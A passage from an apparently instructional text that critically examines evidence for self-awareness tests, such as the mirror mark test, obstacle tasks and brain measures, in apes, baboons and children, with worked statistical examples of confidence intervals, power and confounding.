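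The chimpanzees opened the box on the pole in 98% of attempts on average, and the gorillas in 97%. The researchers recorded only 27 instances of mirror-guided behaviour, of which 22 came from a chimpanzee called Erika, four from another chimpanzee and one from a gorilla. Erika had an abscess on her nose at the time and used the mirror to inspect it, so she had a reason to look that the others lacked.

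Across the 21 apes in the comparison, the two scores correlated at 0.123 (df = 19, *p* = 0.594). Vanhooland and colleagues report this as no correlation, but 21 animals cannot support a conclusion that firm. The 95% confidence interval comes from the same conversion to *z* used earlier for sample sizes:

*z* = ½ ln(1.123 ÷ 0.877) = 0.124

0.124 ± 1.96 ÷ √(21 − 3) = −0.34 to 0.59

Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.53. The true correlation could be zero or as high as the 0.45 between the two self-awareness tests in the invented matrix. A sample of 21 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.58 or higher.

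Even this interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. If the three apes that used the mirror on themselves were all among the 21, the other 18 scored zero, and one chimpanzee, Erika, accounts for about 92% of the variation in mirror scores. The correlation then depends mostly on whether Erika opened a box slightly more or less efficiently than average. Nearly all the box scores were also close to the maximum. Vanhooland and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend a harder obstacle task.

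Shared method is unlikely to have raised the correlation, since the box task used food but no mirror, and the mirror task used no food. The apes ranged from 8 to 61 years old, and the researchers did not adjust the correlation for age or species. But neither age nor species had a detectable effect on how efficiently the apes opened the box, so they are unlikely to have created or hidden much of a relationship.

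The gorillas did as well as the chimpanzees on the box but showed almost no mirror-guided behaviour, which may be the more informative result. Vanhooland and colleagues consider several explanations. The mirror task may miss many self-aware animals, especially as it offers no food. The tasks may measure different aspects of self-awareness. Or the box may not require self-awareness, because an ape could solve it with a body schema, the largely unconscious sense of the body's size, weight and position that guides movement. The mirror task is supposed to require a body image, which is reflective knowledge of one's body.

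Several details of the experiment make the body-schema explanation hard to dismiss. An ape that pulls at a lid while standing on it can feel resistance, which may be enough to make it step off. The apes had also practised opening the same box in easier positions, and they could watch each other. Vanhooland and colleagues say that they cannot exclude learning or sensory feedback. Even a study that found the same lack of correlation in a much larger sample would need to control for these simpler solutions before anyone could say that self-awareness has separate parts.

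### The mark test and the shopping cart in infants

The expectation that the two tasks would correlate in apes came from a study of children, *The development of body self-awareness* (Moore, Mealiea et al., 2007). The researchers encouraged infants standing on a mat attached to the shopping cart to push the cart to their mothers. As a control, they put a heavy object on the mat in place of the child. Significantly more 21-month-olds than 15-month-olds realised they had to step off the mat, but there was no age difference in dealing with the heavy object.

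Moore and colleagues found that infants who did better on the cart task were more likely to pass the mark test. Vanhooland and colleagues call this correlation relatively low, while Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, in *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, call it moderate. Both groups report that Moore and colleagues suspected that the tests measure different aspects of self-awareness.

The interpretation of the correlation depends on the children's ages. Vanhooland and colleagues describe the children who took both tests as 18-month-olds, and comparing children of a single age removes most of the influence of age. Combining the 15- and 21-month-olds could produce a correlation through age alone. Suppose that a quarter of the younger children and three-quarters of the older ones pass each test, and that the tests are unrelated within each age group. If the groups are the same size, the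 correlation in the combined sample is 0.25, entirely because of age.

The heavy-object version provides some evidence of discriminant validity. It used the same cart and required similar problem-solving, but only the version in which the child was the obstacle correlated with the mark test. If ability with carts and mats explained that correlation, both versions should have correlated with the mark test. But finding that one correlation is significant and the other is not does not prove that the two correlations differ.

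Ross and colleagues repeated the comparison with infants aged 15 to 18 months in rural Zambia, urban Scotland and urban Turkey. For the mark, the mother discreetly put a sticker on the infant's forehead. Among the 74 infants who completed both tests, the correlation was 0.006, with a 95% interval from about −0.22 to 0.23. Unlike the ape study, this study gives reason to doubt a moderate correlation in the population sampled.

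Combining data from three countries can also distort a correlation, and here it would have lowered the result. The Scottish infants did best on the mark test and worst on the cart task, while the Zambian infants did worst on the mark test and better than the Scots on the cart task. These differences were modest, so they could have hidden an average correlation within countries of only about 0.1. Ross and colleagues also tested the association separately in each country and found nothing significant, but groups of 21 to 29 infants were too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

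Age is unlikely to explain the result because the infants were all within a few months of each other. Unreliable scoring is more of a concern. When two people scored the same videos of the cart task, their initial agreement was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.87 for the mark test. They disagreed about infants who moved a foot off the mat apparently by accident, but later agreed to count these cases as failures. Treating the two agreement figures as reliabilities and correcting for them raises the upper end of the interval from 0.23 to about 0.33, which is still consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

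Differences in method could also have hidden a common ability. Over 90% of the Scottish and Turkish infants regularly played with mirrors, compared with 15% of the Zambians, and nine Zambian infants would not go near the cart. The tasks also depend on different motives, since an infant passes the cart task by doing what an adult wants, but passes the mark test only if it cares enough about its appearance to investigate the sticker. Ross and colleagues interpret the national differences as evidence that children first express self-awareness in the setting their culture emphasises, either as independent individuals or in relation to others.

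Recordings of mothers and infants playing with stacking cups gave some support for this. Infants whose mothers spoke to them more were more likely to pass the mark test (a correlation of 0.25) and less likely to pass the cart task (−0.27). Tests of the same construct should relate to other variables in the same direction, so this casts some doubt on the idea that both tests measure the same thing. But when the researchers included both country and parenting in their analysis, no parenting measure was a significant independent predictor. Some other difference between the countries, such as experience with mirrors, could therefore be responsible.

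### From nine months to four years

Some tests of self-awareness suit only a particular age. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (2015), Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues followed 89 German children to see whether those who did well on an early measure also did well on a later one.

At nine months, the infants took the still-face task, in which an adult plays normally with the infant, then stops responding and either stares blankly or turns away. The researchers recorded whether the infant smiled less, looked at the adult less and tried to restart the game. At 12 months, the infant faced two adults who each had the same toy as the infant. One copied the infant, while the other made a different movement at exactly the same time. Infants scored higher if they looked and smiled more at the adult copying them, and if they tested that adult by suddenly changing their own actions.

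The children took the mark test at 24 months. At four years they took a delayed self-recognition task, in which an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on the child's forehead during a filmed game. About two minutes after the game, the child watched the video. Children scored higher the sooner they reached for the sticker on their own heads. Because a recording doesn't move with the child as a mirror image does, the task is meant to require children to connect their present selves with their past ones.

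These are the main correlations between different tasks, with 95% intervals calculated from the number of children:

| Earlier measure | Later measure | Children | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling less at a still face, 9 months | Noticing imitation, 12 months | 47 | 0.29 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| Looking less at a still face, 9 months | Mark test, 24 months | 50 | 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.53 |
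| Noticing imitation, 12 months | Mark test, 24 months | 51 | 0.09 | −0.19 to 0.36 |
| Noticing imitation, 12 months | Delayed video, 4 years | 39 | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Mark test, 24 months | Delayed video, 4 years | 49 | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.50 |

None of the still-face measures predicted the delayed video score, with all three correlations between −0.03 and 0.01. Trying to restart the game did not predict any of the later self measures.

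Kristen-Antonow and colleagues see two paths of development in these results, one from looking behaviour at nine months to the mark test, and another from noticing imitation to recognising oneself in a delayed video. They conclude that the self is a construct with several moderately related dimensions. The data are too imprecise to establish separate paths. Noticing imitation correlated at 0.36 with the video task and 0.09 with the mark test, but the two intervals overlap so widely that the true correlations could easily be equal. Only three of the 12 correlations the researchers examined between self measures from different tasks were significant.

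Age cannot explain the correlations, because the children were within a few days or weeks of the same age at each of the first three stages. Gender could contribute, because 85% of the girls but only 51% of the boys passed the mark test at 24 months. When the researchers held gender constant, the correlation with the delayed video fell from 0.36 to 0.32 for noticing imitation and from 0.26 to 0.23 for the mark test. They describe the 0.23 correlation as marginally significant, with *p* = 0.05, but a two-sided test of a correlation that size would give about 0.12.

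Shared method affects some of these pairs more than others. In both the mark test and the video task, an experimenter secretly marks a child and waits for the child to reach for the mark, so a child who dislikes having things on its face may do well on both. Smiling at an experimenter counts towards both the still-face and the imitation scores. Noticing imitation at 12 months and reaching for a sticker at four years have very little in common, so their correlation is the most interesting one in the study, but it comes from just 39 of the original 89 children and needs repeating.

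### Mirror self-recognition and imitating others

The psychologist Jens Asendorpf and his colleagues studied whether children who recognise themselves are also more likely to engage in synchronic imitation, in which a child and a partner do the same thing with similar objects at the same time. They thought that this requires some awareness of the other person's point of view, and that such awareness should develop together with self-awareness. They first tested the idea with pairs of toddlers who did not know each other. In a 1996 study, they also examined whether children notice when another person's behaviour depends on their own.

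According to Kristen-Antonow and colleagues' summary of this research, how much 19-month-olds engaged in synchronic imitation depended on whether they recognised themselves in a mirror. They also cite one study that found strong relations between self-recognition and imitation at 18 months, and another in which the two abilities appeared at around the same age but were unrelated across children. This last result shows why similar ages of onset do not establish convergent validity.

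When synchronic imitation does correlate with mirror self-recognition, a shared method is an unlikely cause, because imitation involves neither a mirror nor a mark. Testing children at about 18 or 19 months also limits the effect of age. But a sociable, alert toddler who is comfortable with strangers may both imitate more and take more interest in the mirror. Synchronic imitation is also meant to measure awareness of others. A correlation with self-recognition therefore supports a theory about how the two are connected, but it is less direct evidence of convergent validity than agreement between two tests of self-awareness. A developmental psychologist who wanted to show that self-awareness is distinct from awareness of others would even prefer a low correlation.

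### Brain connectivity in 18-month-olds

Brain measures have a clear advantage for convergent validity because a child does not have to touch a mark, push a cart or copy anyone. In *Fronto-temporoparietal connectivity and self-awareness in 18-month-olds* (2019), Bulgarelli, Blasi and colleagues compared toddlers who passed the mark test with toddlers of the same age who did not. They fitted each child with a cap that shines near-infrared light through the skull and measures changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The child then sat on a parent's lap and watched a video of coloured bubbles.

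The researchers calculated functional connectivity, or how closely the signals from different brain regions rose and fell together. They were interested in the default mode network, a set of regions active in adults at rest and when they think about themselves. They hypothesized that if the mark test reflects self-awareness, children who pass should have stronger connections between the front parts of this network and those towards the back and sides of the brain.

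The 18 toddlers who passed the mark test had stronger connections between the middle of the prefrontal cortex and two regions on the right side of the brain than the 22 who failed. Expressed as correlations with passing, the differences are about 0.40 and 0.53. Both remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They are probably overestimates, because they are the only two significant results among six regions in a small sample. The equipment also measures deoxygenated blood, and none of the regional differences was significant in that signal.

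Age does not explain the result, since the groups' average ages were 555 and 551 days. General brain maturity might, because children of the same age can differ in brain development. Bulgarelli and colleagues found that some connections outside the network were also stronger in the toddlers who passed. Even so, the counts are more consistent with a link specific to the network. In the oxygenated signal, 8 of 72 possible connections within the network were significantly stronger in these toddlers, compared with 13 of 363 elsewhere. Chance alone would produce about 2 and 9. The connections are not independent of each other, so this comparison is only a rough guide, and the researchers accept that they would need MRI scans to rule out general maturity.

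The scoring of the mark test is a weakness. A toddler passed by touching the marked cheek, the nose or the other cheek, and the experimenter had applied the mark while pretending to wipe the toddler's nose. Some of those who passed may have touched their faces only because they had just been wiped. The sample was also selective. Another 52 toddlers contributed no usable data, mostly because they did not sit quietly for long enough or because of problems with the cap, so the results describe unusually calm toddlers.

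Stronger connectivity also doesn't necessarily indicate self-awareness. In adults, the default mode network is active when people remember their own past, plan for the future and think about what others are thinking. Stronger connections in a toddler could be related to any of these abilities. The study is good evidence that passing the mark test is associated with something other than an interest in mirrors, but weaker evidence that it is associated with self-awareness.

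In *How does the developing mind construct a self?* (2026), Victoria Southgate, who worked on the connectivity study, combines it with two behavioural findings. In one, 18-month-olds who recognised themselves in a mirror were better at remembering objects assigned to themselves, while those who did not were better at remembering objects assigned to someone else. In the other, only those who recognised themselves seemed to experience a conflict when their view of a situation differed from another person's. Southgate argues that general cognitive development explains neither finding, since the groups did not differ on other measures.

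The memory result is more persuasive because the advantage reverses. A toddler with a better memory in general should remember both kinds of object better, so general memory would not explain the reversal. The memory test also has no mirror, so a shared method would not explain its correlation with the mark test. Evidence that the other measures correlate with each other is missing. If connectivity, memory for one's own objects and conflict between perspectives all reflect self-awareness, they should correlate with each other in the same toddlers, as well as with the mark test.

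### Brain anatomy in chimpanzees

Researchers have also compared self-recognition with brain structure in chimpanzees. Bulgarelli and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees that passed the mark test had stronger white-matter connections (long fibres that link distant brain regions) between the right frontal and parietal areas. William Hopkins and colleagues (2019) then compared self-recognition with the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 67 chimpanzees. Vanhooland and colleagues cite both studies to suggest that chimpanzees may respond differently to mirrors partly because their brain anatomy differs.

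A sample of 67 is large for chimpanzees and gives an 80% chance of detecting a single correlation of about 0.34. But Hopkins and colleagues examined points all over the cortex as well as selected regions, and the more places researchers examine, the stronger a correlation must be to stand out from chance.

Brain scans and mirror tests use different methods, but age could affect the results of both. According to research that Vanhooland and colleagues cite, about 80% of chimpanzees aged 8 to 16 show signs of self-recognition, compared with 35% of older ones. If cortical thickness also changes with age, the two measures will tend to correlate even if thickness has nothing to do with self-recognition. Researchers comparing them therefore have to hold age constant.

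Even with age held constant, differences in brain anatomy don't show which ability lets some chimpanzees pass the mark test. Frontal and parietal regions also help primates guide their hands by sight, which an ape needs to do when it uses a mirror to find a mark. A chimpanzee with better connections between these regions might be more self-aware or just better at using mirrors. Researchers could investigate this by scanning chimpanzees that have taken both a mark test and an obstacle test hard enough for some of them to fail. If the same anatomical differences predicted success on both tests, skill with mirrors could not fully explain the results.

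## Checking a test against general cognitive ability and language in animals and children

Toddlers and chimpanzees that pass the mark test differ from those that fail in their brain connections and, in some samples, in how they imitate or remember. Higher general cognitive ability in those that pass could explain all of these differences. To check this, researchers need to measure general cognitive ability in the same individuals, using tasks without mirrors or marks, and also measure language in the children.

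### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The Primate Cognition Test Battery is a fixed set of tasks that researchers have given to apes, monkeys, lemurs and children. Esther Herrmann and colleagues assembled it for a 2007 comparison of chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. According to *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020), children and chimpanzees had similar skills with objects, but children were better at dealing with other individuals, particularly at learning from them.

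The full battery has ten physical tasks and six social ones, in six groups. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave it to 106 chimpanzees and 34 bonobos in African sanctuaries. The last two columns of this table give the average share of trials each species got right, with males and females combined.

| Group | Tasks | What the ape has to do | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
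|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4 | Find hidden food, including after the experimenter moves, rotates or swaps the hiding places | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Quantities | 2 | Choose the larger of two amounts, sometimes after the experimenter adds more | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Tools and causality | 4 | Locate food by its noise or by the shape it gives a cover, reach it with a stick, choose the tool that works | 0.66 | 0.51 |
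| Social learning | 1 | Solve a simple problem after watching a person solve it | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Communication | 3 | Use a person's cues to find food, and gesture to a person to get it | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Follow a person's gaze, and work out what a person was trying to do | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Each ape worked alone with a human experimenter and finished the battery in three to five hours, spread over several days. None of the tasks uses a mirror or requires the ape to notice anything about its own body, so the battery is a reasonable control for the mark test. Apes that pass the mark test should do better on most of the battery if passing reflects general ability, but should have no advantage on at least some of the tasks if it reflects something narrower.

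Two groups can have similar total scores but differ in specific abilities. Chimpanzees averaged 0.52 and bonobos 0.50 over the six groups of tasks, but chimpanzees were significantly better at tools and causality, and bonobos at theory of mind. The same could happen with apes that pass and apes that fail the mark test, so a tester should also compare their physical and social scores separately.

### How well the battery measures general ability

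*Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, a study of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, shows how to build an overall score. The researchers converted results from 99 chimpanzees on 13 battery tasks to z-scores, which measure distance from the group average in standard deviations, then averaged each animal's z-scores. Nine of the 13 tasks were physical, so the overall score mostly reflects skill with objects.

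An average like this measures general ability only to the extent that the tasks have something in common, and researchers do not agree on how much they do in animals. In the executive-function study by Völter and colleagues, the single common factor explained just 19% of the variation in chimpanzees' scores. Suppose that the 13 battery tasks are about as closely related, with an average correlation of 0.19 between any two. The standard formula for the reliability of an average then gives:

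(13 × 0.19) ÷ (1 + 12 × 0.19) = 2.47 ÷ 3.28 = 0.75

This is the reliability of the average as a measure of what the tasks share. It would be adequate for most purposes but poor for a control. In the earlier example of two tests that share only ability, controlling for a measure this reliable would still leave a correlation of about 0.19 between them.

Single tasks are much less dependable, because many have so few trials that an ape can succeed by guessing. In a six-trial task with two options, about 11% of apes that guessed every time would get at least five right.

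Fichtel and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how finely the battery measures ability. They gave it to three species of lemur and found that the lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but matched them on the social ones. They interpret this as evidence that primates have separate abilities for different domains. Their comparison uses species averages, though, so it cannot show whether one chimpanzee is generally brighter than another. On the quantity tasks, gray mouse lemurs scored 64%, close to the chimpanzees' 68%, although their brains are less than a hundredth of the size. The two species may judge quantities about equally well, but guessing alone gives 50%, so the tasks may instead be too coarse to detect much difference in ability.

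Age complicates the use of the battery too. In Herrmann and colleagues' sample, older apes did better on tools and causality (a correlation of 0.33) and worse on theory of mind (−0.26). Older chimpanzees also seem less likely to recognise themselves in mirrors. If passing the mark test correlated at −0.30 with age, age alone would produce these correlations:

- with tools and causality: −0.30 × 0.33 = −0.10
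- with theory of mind: −0.30 × −0.26 = 0.08

Both are small, but they push the results towards a link between self-recognition and social skill and away from a link with physical skill. Several researchers have predicted this pattern, so they need to hold age constant before counting it as support.

### The mark test and social skills in chimpanzees

Chimpanzees vary enough in self-recognition to make these comparisons possible. *Investigating Individual Differences in Chimpanzee Mirror Self-Recognition and Cortical Thickness* (Hopkins, Latzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 35% of chimpanzees in a sample of more than 100 showed no self-recognition, as did 45% in a sample of 73. Vanhooland and colleagues report that only a quarter to a third of the individuals tested pass across nonhuman animals generally.

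Recording only a pass or a fail weakens a test's correlation with general cognitive ability. Suppose self-recognition varies smoothly among chimpanzees, and an animal passes if it has more than a certain amount. If scores are normally distributed and 55% of the animals pass, the correlation between passing and ability would be about 80% of the correlation between self-recognition and ability. If 25% pass, it would be about 73%. An underlying correlation of 0.40 would therefore appear as 0.32 at the 55% pass rate, and a study of 73 chimpanzees would have about an 80% chance of detecting it.

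Two theories predict that different abilities should go with self-recognition. According to the social cognition hypothesis, apes recognise themselves as a by-product of a kind of self-awareness that evolved because it helped them deal with one another. The main competing explanation is secondary representation, the ability to hold in mind a model that differs from what one currently perceives. An ape would use this ability to work out where food must be after someone has moved it out of sight, and might also use it in front of a mirror to compare the image with an idea of its own body.

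In the first direct test of the social hypothesis, chimpanzees that recognized themselves in a mark test tended to do significantly better on a set of social cognition tests than those that failed. The researchers concluded that their data overall fitted the social hypothesis better than the secondary representation hypothesis. However, chimpanzees with higher general ability could do better on both the mark test and the social tests. The researchers do not mention controlling for general ability in their summary, so the result does not show that the link would survive such a control. The poorer fit of the secondary representation hypothesis is some evidence against an explanation based on general ability, which should help with secondary representation tasks as well as social ones.

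The evidence on perspective-taking, the ability to tell what someone else can see, was weaker. The researchers gave relatively few animals two tests of this ability, a back-turned test and an over-the-shoulder test. They suggested that low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, may have contributed to their negative results. From simulations of similar samples, they estimated that their group comparisons had a power of at most 0.50 for the back-turned test and 0.20 for the over-the-shoulder test. When they calculated correlations instead, the back-turned test gave a significant positive result. The estimated power of the correlations was 0.56 for the back-turned test and 0.11 for the over-the-shoulder test.

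These power estimates add less information than they seem to, because the researchers based them on the effects they had observed. Power calculated this way is largely the *p*-value in another form. A result exactly at the 5% significance level has an observed power of about 0.50 whatever the sample size, and a nonsignificant result has less, so every negative result looks underpowered. It would be more useful to calculate the smallest true effect the sample had a good chance of detecting, which can be done before collecting any data. The estimates do show that the evidence about perspective-taking is fragile, since the back-turned test was significant in one analysis and not in the other.

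*Cognitive and Neuroanatomical Foundations of Individual Differences in Mirror Self-Recognition in Chimpanzees* (2023) also presents data from Hopkins's laboratory on the cognitive and brain correlates of self-recognition. In the cortical thickness study, he and his colleagues had suggested that self-recognition may be a foundation for imitation, empathy and understanding what others think. That theory predicts a link between the mark test and social skill, so the worrying result would be an equally strong link with physical skill.

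### Recognising imitation and the two halves of the battery

Pope, Russell and Hopkins (2015), in *The association between imitation recognition and socio-communicative competencies in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, directly compared links with social and physical skill, but they studied imitation recognition (noticing that someone else is copying you) rather than the mark test. They point out that a mirror is the most precise imitator, and that many chimpanzees facing one for the first time make movements that seem to test whether the image will follow.

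They tested 49 chimpanzees aged 15 to 44. Each animal had three sessions of four three-minute trials. In two of the four trials, an experimenter copied whatever the chimpanzee did. In the others, depending on the session, the experimenter responded with a different action, performed a prepared series of actions, or did nothing. The researchers looked for three reactions while the chimpanzee watched the experimenter:

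- a testing sequence, which was at least four different behaviours in succession, lasting ten seconds or more
- a repetition of one action at least four times
- an unusual pose held for more than three seconds

One chimpanzee's testing sequence included hitting the mesh with its hands and feet, doing a handstand and turning round quickly. All three reactions were more common when the experimenter was copying than in any control condition, which is good evidence that the chimpanzees noticed the copying. Two observers who scored some of the same trials agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.80 for sequences to 0.92 for poses.

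For each reaction, Pope and colleagues called a chimpanzee consistent if it showed the reaction to being copied in at least two of the three sessions. They then compared consistent and inconsistent chimpanzees on a version of the battery with eight physical and four social tasks. Chimpanzees that consistently produced testing sequences did better on the social tasks but not on the physical ones. The statistical test for this difference between the domains gave *F*(1, 45) = 7.37 and *p* = 0.009. Its size, expressed as a correlation, is:

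√(7.37 ÷ (7.37 + 45)) = 0.38

This is the correlation between consistently producing testing sequences and having a higher social score relative to one's physical score, controlling for sex. The 95% interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

Unlike the researchers who used the shopping cart with infants, Pope and colleagues tested directly whether one difference was larger than the other. Their result would also remain significant after a standard correction for testing three reactions. But two of the three reactions, repetitions and poses, showed no such difference between the social and physical totals, so they did not support the main finding.

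In a separate analysis of all 12 tasks, both sequences and repetitions were related to performance. The consistent chimpanzees were better at gesturing to show where food was, at using a person's cues, and at choosing a visible or audible signal depending on whether the person was looking. They were not significantly better at following a person's gaze or at any of the physical tasks.

Pope and colleagues did not control for a general ability score. Comparing the social and physical scores partly controls for general ability, because it cancels out any ability that helped equally with both, but not one that helped more with the social tasks. A lack of trials is unlikely to have hidden an effect on the physical score, since each animal had 61 physical trials and only 21 social ones. However, most of the physical trials were choices between a few options, so lucky guesses could have obscured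 real differences in ability.

A shared method may be a more serious problem. The imitation test required a chimpanzee to interact with a person on the other side of the mesh, and the three social tasks on which the groups differed all involved communicating with a person. The groups did not differ significantly on gaze following, which required only looking up. The same two experimenters worked on both the imitation test and the battery. A chimpanzee that had learned that these people respond to it might try more actions when copied and also gesture more effectively for food. Pope and colleagues say that practice at social tasks might influence imitation recognition, or the reverse. A tester could check this with a social task in which chimpanzees interact only with each other.

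Age is another possible explanation, because the animals ranged widely in age and the analysis included sex but not age. The findings also may not apply to the mark test. Among the German children described earlier, noticing imitation at 12 months correlated only 0.09 with passing the mark test a year later.

### Mental age in children

General ability grows so quickly in the second year of life that it is hard to separate from age. Children with developmental delays can help separate the two, because their mental age differs from their age in years. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score on a set of cognitive tests. If passing the mark test depends on general development, a three-year-old with a mental age of 15 months should usually fail, and should start to pass at about the same mental age as other toddlers.

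When an autistic child does not recognise their own reflection, autism researchers have to consider that the cause could be something specific to autism or a general developmental delay. Suppose 36 of 60 autistic four-year-olds pass the mark test, when nearly all other four-year-olds would. Only four of the 24 children with a mental age below 20 months pass, compared with 32 of the 36 with a higher mental age. If other toddlers with the same mental ages pass at similar rates, general delay is enough to explain the difference, without a specific difficulty with self-recognition.

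CARTA's *Self-Recognition of Mirror Reflection*, a summary from a research centre on human origins, reports that autistic children who did poorly on mirror self-recognition also did poorly on object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The battery for apes tests this too. A general delay would explain both difficulties. So would a specific weakness in secondary representation, since a child may need to hold a model in mind both to follow a hidden object and to recognise a reflection. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding tasks that need no such model, such as matching shapes. A general delay should lower scores on those tasks as well.

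Matching children by mental age removes less of the difference in ability than it appears to. Suppose that the autistic children in a study have an average mental age of 20 months, that the comparison children average 30 months, and that the mental-age test has a reliability of 0.80. The researchers choose children from both groups who score 25 months. An autistic child with that score is above the group's average and has probably had some good luck, while a comparison child with the same score has probably had some bad luck. The best estimates of their true mental ages are:

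- autistic children: 20 + 0.80 × (25 − 20) = 24 months
- comparison children: 30 + 0.80 × (25 − 30) = 26 months

Two months is a large gap for a test that infants typically begin to pass between 18 and 24 months of age. The autistic children might pass less often only because their true mental ages are lower. To reduce the gap, researchers can use a more reliable test or average several tests given on different days.

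Finding that passing depends on mental age would also not show whether the mark test measures anything besides general development. To find out, researchers need to compare children of the same mental age and see whether those who pass also do better on other self-awareness tests. The memory and perspective findings that Southgate describes come close to this, because the toddlers who recognised themselves did not differ from the rest on other measures. But finding no difference is weaker evidence than holding a score constant, because small groups can differ meaningfully in ability without the difference being statistically significant.

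### Language in children

Chimpanzees can pass the mark test without human language, but language could still help explain why one toddler passes and another fails.

Bard and colleagues examined several features of the mark test in two experimental studies, one with infant chimpanzees and one with human infants. Applying the mark openly rather than secretly did not improve self-recognition. Help from the mother did appear to improve infants' performance, and the researchers suggest that she may have prompted well-rehearsed verbal responses, such as the child's own name. With comparable procedures and scoring, the human and chimpanzee infants performed about equally well. Part of any apparent human advantage on the test may therefore come from the help children receive and from how testers score them.

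The mother's help could also work by directing the child's attention to the mirror or making a strange room less frightening, neither of which requires the child to talk. A tester could separate these effects by having some mothers point silently at the mirror and others ask, "Who is there?" The tester would score touching the mark separately from saying a name.

Measuring vocabulary as well would show which children benefit from the question. In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of children who touch the mark:

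| | Silent pointing | Spoken question |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller vocabulary | 45% | 50% |
| Larger vocabulary | 50% | 75% |

The children with larger vocabularies have an advantage of only five percentage points with silent pointing, but 25 points with the spoken question. The spoken question would then account for most of the relationship between language and passing, and the tester could remove that part by using silent pointing instead. If the advantage had been 25 points in both conditions, changing the prompt would not help, and the tester would have to control for vocabulary statistically.

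A statistical control for vocabulary needs to take age into account as well, because older toddlers both know more words and pass the mark test more often. Suppose that passing correlates 0.40 with vocabulary and 0.50 with age, and that vocabulary correlates 0.60 with age. With age held constant, the correlation between passing and vocabulary is:

(0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60) ÷ √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.10 ÷ 0.69 = 0.14

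In such a sample, the apparent effect of language would be mostly an effect of age. To find out whether two self-awareness tests agree only because of language, a tester should therefore hold both age and vocabulary constant.

The choice of vocabulary measure also affects the result. Toddlers usually understand many more words than they say. A measure of comprehension is more useful if children might fail the test because they don't understand the adults, and a measure of speech is more useful if they can pass by answering with a name. In either case, the tester should leave out the child's own name and words such as "me" and "mine". A score that includes them partly measures how children refer to themselves, so controlling for it could remove some of the variation in self-awareness that the test is meant to detect.

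## Checking a test against motivation, attention and temperament

To pass the mark test, an animal that recognises itself must also look in the mirror long enough to notice the mark, and must care enough to touch it. Suppose that 60% of the chimpanzees in a colony recognise themselves, that 80% of these notice the mark, and that 50% of those that notice it care enough to touch it. The pass rate will be 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 24%. In a second colony with the same rates of self-recognition and noticing, but where 90% of those that notice the mark care enough to touch it, the pass rate will be 43%. Anyone who compared only the pass rates would wrongly conclude that the second colony was more self-aware.

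An animal that can recognize itself may fail the mark test out of indifference, but also because it threatens its reflection, avoids the reflection's gaze, or finds the mirror so interesting that it ignores the mark. Its reaction depends partly on its temperament, meaning lasting tendencies such as boldness or anxiety.

False passes happen when an animal touches the mark without using the mirror to find it, for instance because it can smell or feel the dye. Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, mention a 45-year-old gorilla, Otto, who touched a water bottle to his face and got paint on the bottle. Seeing that paint could have alerted him to the mark without the mirror.

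### Marks the animal can see directly

The simplest way to find out whether an animal cares about marks is to put one where the animal can see it without a mirror. Suarez and Gallup (1981), in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, did this with four gorillas. They gave the gorillas 80 hours with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and marked their wrists and faces. The gorillas showed interest in the wrist marks but did not touch the face marks, even in front of the mirror.

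These four gorillas were evidently interested in the dye. But they could see the wrist marks without a mirror, so they may still not have looked at their reflections closely enough to notice the facial marks. The sample is also small. If a third of all gorillas could pass, four chosen at random would all fail about 20% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔).

Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, used the same control with a much larger sample of wild chacma baboons in Namibia. They left mirrors near the baboons' water points and made the marks with a laser pointer, which avoided capturing or anaesthetising the animals. The experimenter stood 5 to 10 metres away and moved the dot slowly to attract attention. They also shone the laser on the baboons' faces without a mirror, to check whether the baboons could feel it and how often they touched their faces when they could not see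 the mark.

| Position of the dot | Mirror | Tests | Tests with at least one touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot | No | 123 | 79 (64.2%) |
| Cheek or ear | No | 103 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Cheek or ear | Yes | 135 | 1 (0.7%) |

If all the baboons had recognised themselves, and had cared as much about a dot on the cheek as about one on the hand, they would have touched the cheek dot in about 87 of the 135 mirror tests. Even if only one in ten had recognised itself, we would expect touches in about nine tests.

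The baboons chose whether to visit the mirror, and males accounted for 83% of the mirror tests. Males also touched the directly visible dots at about twice the rate of females, and the rate fell by about 19% with each year of age. Since the baboons at the mirror were mostly male and slightly younger than the rest, they were probably more interested in dots than the average baboon. This makes indifference to the dots an even less likely explanation.

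The study is less convincing about attention. In half of the mirror tests, the baboons had spent 15 minutes or less at a mirror beforehand, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had lived with one for ten days. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that the mirror may have fascinated the baboons so much that they ignored the dot. Their control could not detect this, because they shone the dot on the hand or foot while the baboon was resting away from the mirror. They recommend adding sessions with a mirror and no mark. Researchers could also shine the dot on a baboon's hand while the animal sits at the mirror, to see whether it still touches the dot. Ahmad and colleagues also did not check that the dot was visible in the mirror from every angle.

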